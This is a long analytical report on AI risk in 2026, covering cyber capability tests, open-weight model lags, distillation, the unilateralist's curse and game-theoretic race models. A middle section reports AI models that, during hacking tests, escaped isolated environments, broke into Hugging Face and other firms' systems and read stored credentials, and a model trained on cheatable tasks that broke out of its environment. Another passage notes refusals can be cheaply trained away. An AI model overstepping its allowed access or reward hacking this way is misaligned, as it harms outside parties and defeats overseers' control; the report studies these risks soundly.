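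By December, newer models had passed a much harder test. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that they did so without human help, on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table uses the running times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
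|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the network to remain a challenge for some time. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was smaller than most companies' and had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden or do lasting harm on a defended network. AISI still regards the result as a minimum estimate of their abilities.

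Real software and hardware are harder targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". This is some evidence that a determined defender can still keep these models out, though the comparison did not include the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

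A lead in AI gives defenders limited time to prepare. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. AISI warned that this comparison did not include the jump made by Mythos Preview, so the gap may have widened again. If the lag were ten months, then by about September 2027 anyone could download a model capable of beating the December test.

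The same skill helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and in 2026 they have been finding far more. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, according to VulnCheck. That share has stayed the same while the total has roughly doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, from about 670 to about 1,400. Google also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, as Woollacott reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

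A narrower measure looks better for defenders. The US government keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using. Hinton reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) that additions to this list rose by 37% while published flaws rose by 105%, so additions per published flaw fell by about a third. Some of the newest flaws may not have been exploited yet. Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group that made the comparison, expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

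Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search software for weaknesses. Five months into the project, VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the people who maintain the software, and that 202 had been fixed. Anthropic says the slowest part is having independent people check each finding. An attacker doesn't need to check thousands of flaws, because one that works is enough. However, Glasswing accounts for only about 0.5% of the flaws published in 2026, so its backlog may not be typical. Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, compared with about 100 a month before June.

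Even a finished repair can cause trouble, as Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in Martin's article *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacking AI can tell when it has succeeded, and it loses little when an attempt fails. A defending AI works on systems that people are using, often with no clear sign of whether it has made them safer. A bad repair might shut down the service it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky change. Better AI will not remove this disadvantage unless organisations also trust it to act alone.

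Real attacks lagged behind the advance in capability. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation, though the NCSC's head warned that one could come within months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers often used cheap open models and exploited no new kinds of weakness.

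These attacks weaken the hope that defenders with better AI will win. The victims could have bought access to stronger models than their attackers were using, but they had left familiar weaknesses open. Superior AI protects only the organisations that use it, and attackers can look for those that don't. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI is making attacks cheaper and more frequent, but the damage so far has been too limited to give much support to the idea in Herd's argument that the first attacker could disable every rival.

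### Why biology may be different

Cyber security may be a misleading guide to other kinds of conflict. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to favour attackers by helping states or smaller groups invent new biological weapons. These would be harder to defend against than cyber attacks. A company can often restore its data from a backup, but deaths are irreversible. The response would also be slower. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, whereas scientists would need to identify the disease and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or treatment, while the infection could keep spreading.

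A biological attack is also slower and more physical than hacking. A hacking program gets a result almost at once, whereas a biological experiment can take weeks and fail for reasons that are hard to identify. The novices in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had this kind of trouble even with AI advice. Biological attackers also need materials and equipment, which gives governments and suppliers a chance to stop them. A state with its own laboratories would have fewer of these problems than a lone owner of an AI, but it might still hesitate to release a disease that could infect its own people.

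Biological attacks may therefore be hard to prepare but very hard to stop once they begin. More intelligent AI could help either side, by making pathogens easier to design or vaccines faster to produce. Clean indoor air and good protective masks would help against many airborne diseases, so defenders don't need to predict the exact pathogen. But masks have to be stockpiled and air filters installed before an outbreak, and an attacker can target a country that has done neither.

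## The least careful developer

Defences such as masks and air filters take time to prepare. How much time there is may depend on the least careful developer, because an accident at one company can harm people who have never used its products.

Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster over some period, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.99^4 × 0.8, or about 23%. The table shows how this chance changes when some developers improve.

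| Change | Each careful developer | Careless developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 23% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 0.5% | 20% | 22% |
| The careful four become perfectly safe | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| The careless one halves its risk | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| The careless one matches the others | 1% | 1% | 5% |

A safety method therefore does far more good if the careless developer adopts it than if the careful ones refine it further. The numbers are illustrative, and they apply only if the careless developer's AI is capable enough to cause a disaster. It may not be if careless developers tend to be behind.

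### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers can also go wrong when none of them is careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes agents who can each take a step alone that would significantly affect the others. Each agent wants only what is best for everyone, and acts on its own judgement of whether the step would do more good than harm. Even so, somebody takes the step more often than would be best. Because one agent is enough, the most optimistic agent determines whether the step is taken, and that agent has probably underestimated the danger.

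Suppose releasing a model's weights would do one unit of harm. Each developer estimates the effect with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and releases the weights if the estimate is that release would be beneficial. A single developer would wrongly release the weights about 16% of the time. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one does so is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the five averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance would be only about 1%.

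Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If the release would do one unit of good, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five would wrongly block it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, proposes a principle that would discourage agents from acting alone. In this example, averaging the developers' estimates works better than letting any one of them force or block the release, but rivals would have to share what they know about their models.

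Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding lower, and a developer could make a similar allowance. If four other companies have a comparable model and none has released the weights, the fifth should suspect it has missed a danger. But the others may have held back only to protect their profits, which would not be evidence of danger.

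Real developers don't fit the assumptions perfectly. They want revenue as well as the common good, which makes them more willing to release a model than a purely altruistic developer would be. But they also read the same research and so make some of the same errors, which weakens the curse. If all five made the same estimate, the chance of a harmful release would be 16%, the same as for one developer.

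*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that many forces already discourage people from acting alone, including conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters, so the curse might correct a general excess of caution. This is a fair point about whistleblowers and unorthodox scientists, but a company that releases a powerful model can expect to attract customers and investors rather than be punished. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, so other developers cannot undo it even if their judgement was better.

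### How much care differs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They based the grades on public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. A score of 3.0 is a B, 2.0 a C and 1.0 a D.

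| Company | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
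| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The differences are large, but they don't follow national borders. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, and none has published a safety framework. The experts thought these companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not their own efforts. Yet two of the three scored higher than xAI, an American company. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or that crossing one of the company's danger thresholds would affect whether a model was released. Mistral came last, though it is based in Europe, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

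The grades are a better guide to what companies disclose than to their risk of causing a disaster. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, more than in any other area, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the experts agreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify that any particular model is safe in use. The experts' evidence also ended on 3 June 2026, just before a series of serious accidents.

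The Index does not cover Amazon or Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, although both build leading open-weight models.

Direct tests of models can fill some of the gaps. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model was a few months behind two leading American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on hacking and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. Z.ai ranked fifth of the nine companies in the Index, so a company can rank in the middle and still release a model with almost no protection against misuse.

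Many large companies do not publicly acknowledge the problem. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost none of the 200 mentioned the risk that a race to build AI would compromise safety. A company might manage a risk without mentioning it, and the study omits several of the most capable developers because they are not publicly traded.

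Experts take that risk much more seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for racing between developers or states was about 17%. The experts considered general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks overall.

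### Accidents at the careful companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced for the test. Nobody had told the models to attack real companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

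OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team at the company saw agents going online without permission about a month before a security alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty that day let the test continue. The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also read 956 secrets, including login credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for this kind of behaviour, and it paused some of its work while it reviewed its safety practices.

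The news led Anthropic to check its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. The UK's AISI also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

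Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had spent months strengthening its defences but had given too little attention to tests, especially those run by outsiders.

Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet themselves.

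*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini stopped each time it identified the systems as real. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Google had known about the break-ins since July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the break-ins hadn't warranted an announcement because the model had stopped and done no harm.

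These four companies have the four highest scores in the Index, which suggests that a good rating is compatible with serious failures. They aren't necessarily more dangerous than the other five, since a developer that runs fewer tests, or never searches its records, will find fewer accidents to report. If the careful developers in the opening example each had a 5% chance of disaster instead of 1%, the total risk would be 35%. Halving the risk of all four would reduce the total to 28%, about the same improvement as halving the careless developer's risk, which would reduce it to 27%.

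A lapse may also come from a supplier or from a misunderstanding between companies. The security company Irregular ran the test in which Gemini got out, and it told Sabin that the same security problems had led to incidents with other developers' models. A source said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A shared testing partner can therefore expose several developers to the same failure, even if each is careful with its own systems.

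Care still makes a difference. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them, and it found problems with more than a tenth of the tasks. To see what happens without such checks, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. A developer that skipped these checks could produce a much more dangerous model from similar technology, so the summer's accidents don't show that all developers are equally risky.

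### How far behind the others are

Careless developers matter less if they are always behind the leaders. By the time they build a model, the leaders will have had a similar one for months and could have used that time to discover its dangers, warn people and strengthen defences. The value of this head start depends on its length.

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Even if an open-weight developer is careful, anyone can download its model, however careless they are.

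Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days an open-weight model takes to match an earlier leading score. The research group Epoch AI tracks the same gap on a combined measure of ability, and its *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers hacking. *How far behind are open models?* is an older comparison based on 17 sets of test questions, some public and some private.

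| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall ability, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, first months of 2026 | Overall ability, average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4–6 months |
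| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter estimates may be too short. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public test questions, so these tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. The leaders also have unreleased models, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

But a lag of several months can mean a small difference in ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, and its weights were due to follow by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53.

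OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and expected open models to reach comparable abilities soon. If open models trail by six or seven months in hacking, a downloadable model could match OpenAI's by about January or February 2027. It might take somewhat longer, because these lags are usually measured from a model's release, and OpenAI's model had not yet been released.

Half a year is long enough to warn people and repair a lot of software, but probably not to replace every old computer in a hospital or to develop and distribute a vaccine. Outsiders also benefit from a head start only if the leading developers share their findings, and Google waited about seven weeks to reveal what Gemini had done.

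Even a quick security fix can help attackers, because it reveals the weakness to anyone who studies it before users install the update. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have urged organisations to prepare now. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking AI out of the wrong hands. For hacking, the lag therefore mainly helps organisations that have already started preparing.

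### Copying the leaders

Followers can also shorten the lag by distillation, which means training their own models on answers from a leader's model. This is usually cheaper than discovering the same skills by trial and error, because the answers show what good solutions look like. The copy learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer includes enough refusals in the training data, and a developer who wants a permissive model can leave them out.

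Leaders cannot easily prevent this. They can look for suspicious accounts or limit access to their best models, but every paying customer needs useful answers, which are also what a copier wants.

*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, argues that distillation explains much less of Chinese developers' progress than American companies claim. Chinese developers had released little of note for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying, and some observers took this as proof that they depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, a much better model, despite those defences. Moonshot credits the progress of the previous version, K3, to its own changes to the model's design.

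This is suggestive but not decisive, because Moonshot has an interest in denying that it copied, and it could have combined original engineering with answers collected earlier or without detection. But if its account is mostly right, better defences against distillation would not lengthen the lag by much.

### Safeguards that a user can remove

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers that block dangerous conversations, and the developer has no account to monitor or ban.

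Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model's trained behaviour, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model did, which is why Guest and colleagues estimated the cost at only hundreds of dollars. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data. That would be harder to reverse, since the new owner would have to supply the missing knowledge, but it would not stop a determined expert who already had that knowledge.

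Open weights also have benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt the models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. But the freedom to modify a model also lets people remove its safeguards, so a developer cannot offer these benefits without that risk. For most models the benefits may well outweigh the risk. Releasing the weights becomes harder to justify as models become more capable, because a single misuser could cause a disaster, however many other users benefit.

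### Falling costs

Cost becomes a weaker barrier each year. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's comparison, open models now match the hacking performance that closed models had about four months earlier, and do so at a fraction of the cost. Closed models are also getting cheaper to use. In AISI's December test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was less than half that of GPT-6 Astra.

These are the costs of running a model. Training a leading model from scratch is still far too expensive for most organisations. But someone who wants to misuse AI can download a finished model instead, and a company that wants to build its own can start from one.

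Lower costs therefore increase the number of people and companies able to cause a given amount of harm. In the example of the harmful release, going from five well-meaning developers to ten raised the chance of a mistake from 58% to 82%. A lag gives the world time before those extra developers arrive, but it doesn't make them more careful.

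## How competition lowers safety

More developers can also make each one less careful, because a company that fears losing to a rival may skip tests or release a model early. Its chance of causing a disaster therefore depends partly on its rivals, although the calculations so far have treated that chance as fixed.

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team's capability c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

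The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, which seldom makes up for a lack of skill when µ is large. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, and the one that takes the fewest precautions wins.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. A company that cared only about profit might be at e = 1, because it would earn nothing if a rival took the whole market.

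Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams all face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects:

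- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/µ.
- If it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

When safety is high, the gain is larger than the cost, so every team cuts corners. As they do, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely to end up with a disaster. The teams stop when the gain equals the cost:

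es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Safety cannot go above 1, so teams take every precaution if µ/(en) is 1 or more. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). The table shows this chance for µ = 1.

| Enmity | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Extra teams raise the risk because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. With ten teams, each expects to lose nine times out of ten, so a dangerous design does it little harm on average. But cutting corners improves its chance of winning by just as much as it would with two teams.

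The percentages depend on the arbitrary assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, so they are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. In the top row, merging five teams into two would reduce the risk from 80% to 50%.

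*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. In a big enough market, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### What the teams know about each other

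In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information usually makes the race less safe. Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the formula gives s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take every precaution and the risk is zero.

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it will probably lose. Low safety would hurt it only if it won, so it has little reason to be careful. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. In this example that is x/2, so a strong team with capability 1.6 chooses 0.8, while a weak one with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The stronger team still wins, so a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is 33%.

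If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. A follower can overtake a leader with safety s by reducing its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower would then get about s − Δ on average, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It lets the leader win only if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so s can be at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

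With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The leader is completely safe only if its lead is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races when µ = 2. The average risk across all such races is 42%.

| µ | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everything public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
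| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing must choose one level of safety for every situation, including the many where cutting corners would gain it nothing. With more information, it can cut corners exactly when doing so helps.

The last row shows that publishing everything can still be safer than having each team know only its own capability. Lower enmity makes a bigger difference when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the level of safety a leader with a small lead can maintain, because the follower is more willing to accept defeat. The same change raises a weak team's safety by only a third when each of two teams knows only its own capability.

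More competitors can reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Under these conditions only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

### Luck and losing teams

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. In their model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

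1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, and 73% if m = 10.

A state gains less by cutting corners when a lead is less decisive, so risk generally falls as luck becomes more important. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless small leads nearly settle the race. In one of their worked examples, the two are equally risky at about m = 6.

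This makes the case for openness stronger than it looks in the earlier model. Small leads in AI do not seem decisive now, since several companies sell systems of similar ability and followers catch up within months. That could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the losing state can cause a disaster. If the chance of avoiding one depends equally on the winner's safety and the loser's, the risk rises from 50% to 75% in the simplest case from the first table (two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no luck). Each state now controls only half of the safety it would benefit from, so it invests less. This version fits the accidents of 2026 better than the original, because models from four competing companies broke into real systems during tests, and none of those companies had to win the race first.

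A state that wrongly thinks it is behind can rush to catch up, as the United States did during the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information could have prevented some of this rush. But the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was public, and it started a space race because the two countries were closely matched. The researchers chose cases that match their model's predictions, so these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

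### Laggards who will not give up

In the models so far, when all competitors know where they stand, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds an exception in a model where two states can wait and learn more before they use a risky technology. Each state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, a weaker version it understands better, or nothing for the moment.

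A state that is far behind usually gives up, and so does one that doesn't much mind losing. The danger comes from a hostile state that is behind but still has a realistic chance of winning. If it waits, its rival will probably win, so it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the trailing state causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it could compete with a safer version, and the total risk would fall.

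Stafford and colleagues also show how a safety improvement can backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low (0.3), if each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it. If the chance is below about 17%, both states always use it. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the total risk, because both states would then go ahead. Guest and colleagues describe a similar dangerous valley for a single developer, but a rival makes it harder to escape, since each state's decision to go ahead puts pressure on the other.

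Safety research is still worthwhile in this model. Once the technology is safe enough that both states would use it, every further improvement reduces the risk. States with high enmity reach that point sooner because they are willing to use even dangerous technology. The worry applies mainly to modest improvements in technology that developers would otherwise not have used.

### When rivals can respond

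Real companies repeatedly decide how fast to develop AI, so they can slow down in response to a rival's restraint, which a single race doesn't allow. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of the safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

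Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced but only 10% if they kept pace with safety research, and that the risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. Both firms would then do better by racing as long as the annual chance of disaster from racing is below about 10%. Below that threshold, neither would want to slow down even if it could trust the other to do the same. Most people would consider a much smaller risk unacceptable if the disaster could kill them.

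Restraint becomes possible at higher levels of risk. Over a middle range, the firms face something like the stag hunt between two AI owners, where each holds back if it expects the other to and races if it expects a race. At very high levels of risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. The leading firm would rather pause than take on more risk, and its pause reduces the danger as long as its rival remains behind.

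*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe would not slow the race, because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally and so cancels out when each one compares waiting with deploying. This argument works only if a developer expects the same danger whether it waits or not. A leader that can reduce the danger by pausing has a reason to care how large it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

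Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its latest model, it can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. This is a realistic concern because companies already use unreleased models internally. Their analysis therefore supports openness about internal capabilities, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a single race, information mostly helps teams decide when to cut corners.

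None of these models shows conclusively how much risk competition adds in practice, but in all of them the desire to beat a rival can make a developer accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Whether rivals can avoid this depends on how bad losing would be, how much a small lead is worth, and whether each can see what the other is doing.

### An experiment with human players

Game theory describes what calculating players would do, but people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, asked each to run an imaginary company, and analysed the choices of 338 people.

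In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took a player's company one step forward, and an unsafe move took it one and a half. Two safe moves earned the players 1 unit each, and two unsafe moves earned them 2 each. If only one player made an unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

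Unsafe moves created a risk of a setback, in which the winner would lose everything they had earned in the race. A setback did not affect the loser. A winner who had made only unsafe moves faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who had made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk.

The incentives are easier to see in a race of exactly nine rounds, the average length under the rules. The table shows a player's expected earnings.

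| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who are always unsafe do much worse than two who are always safe. But one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and it adds little risk. So each player has a strong reason to be slightly less careful than the other.

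Participants made unsafe moves 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% and that people who were generally more willing to take risks, as measured by a choice of gambles, would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe play was only just statistically significant.

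The clearest other pattern was that participants tended to copy their rival. A participant who had just played safe was more likely to make an unsafe move next if the rival had just made one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%.

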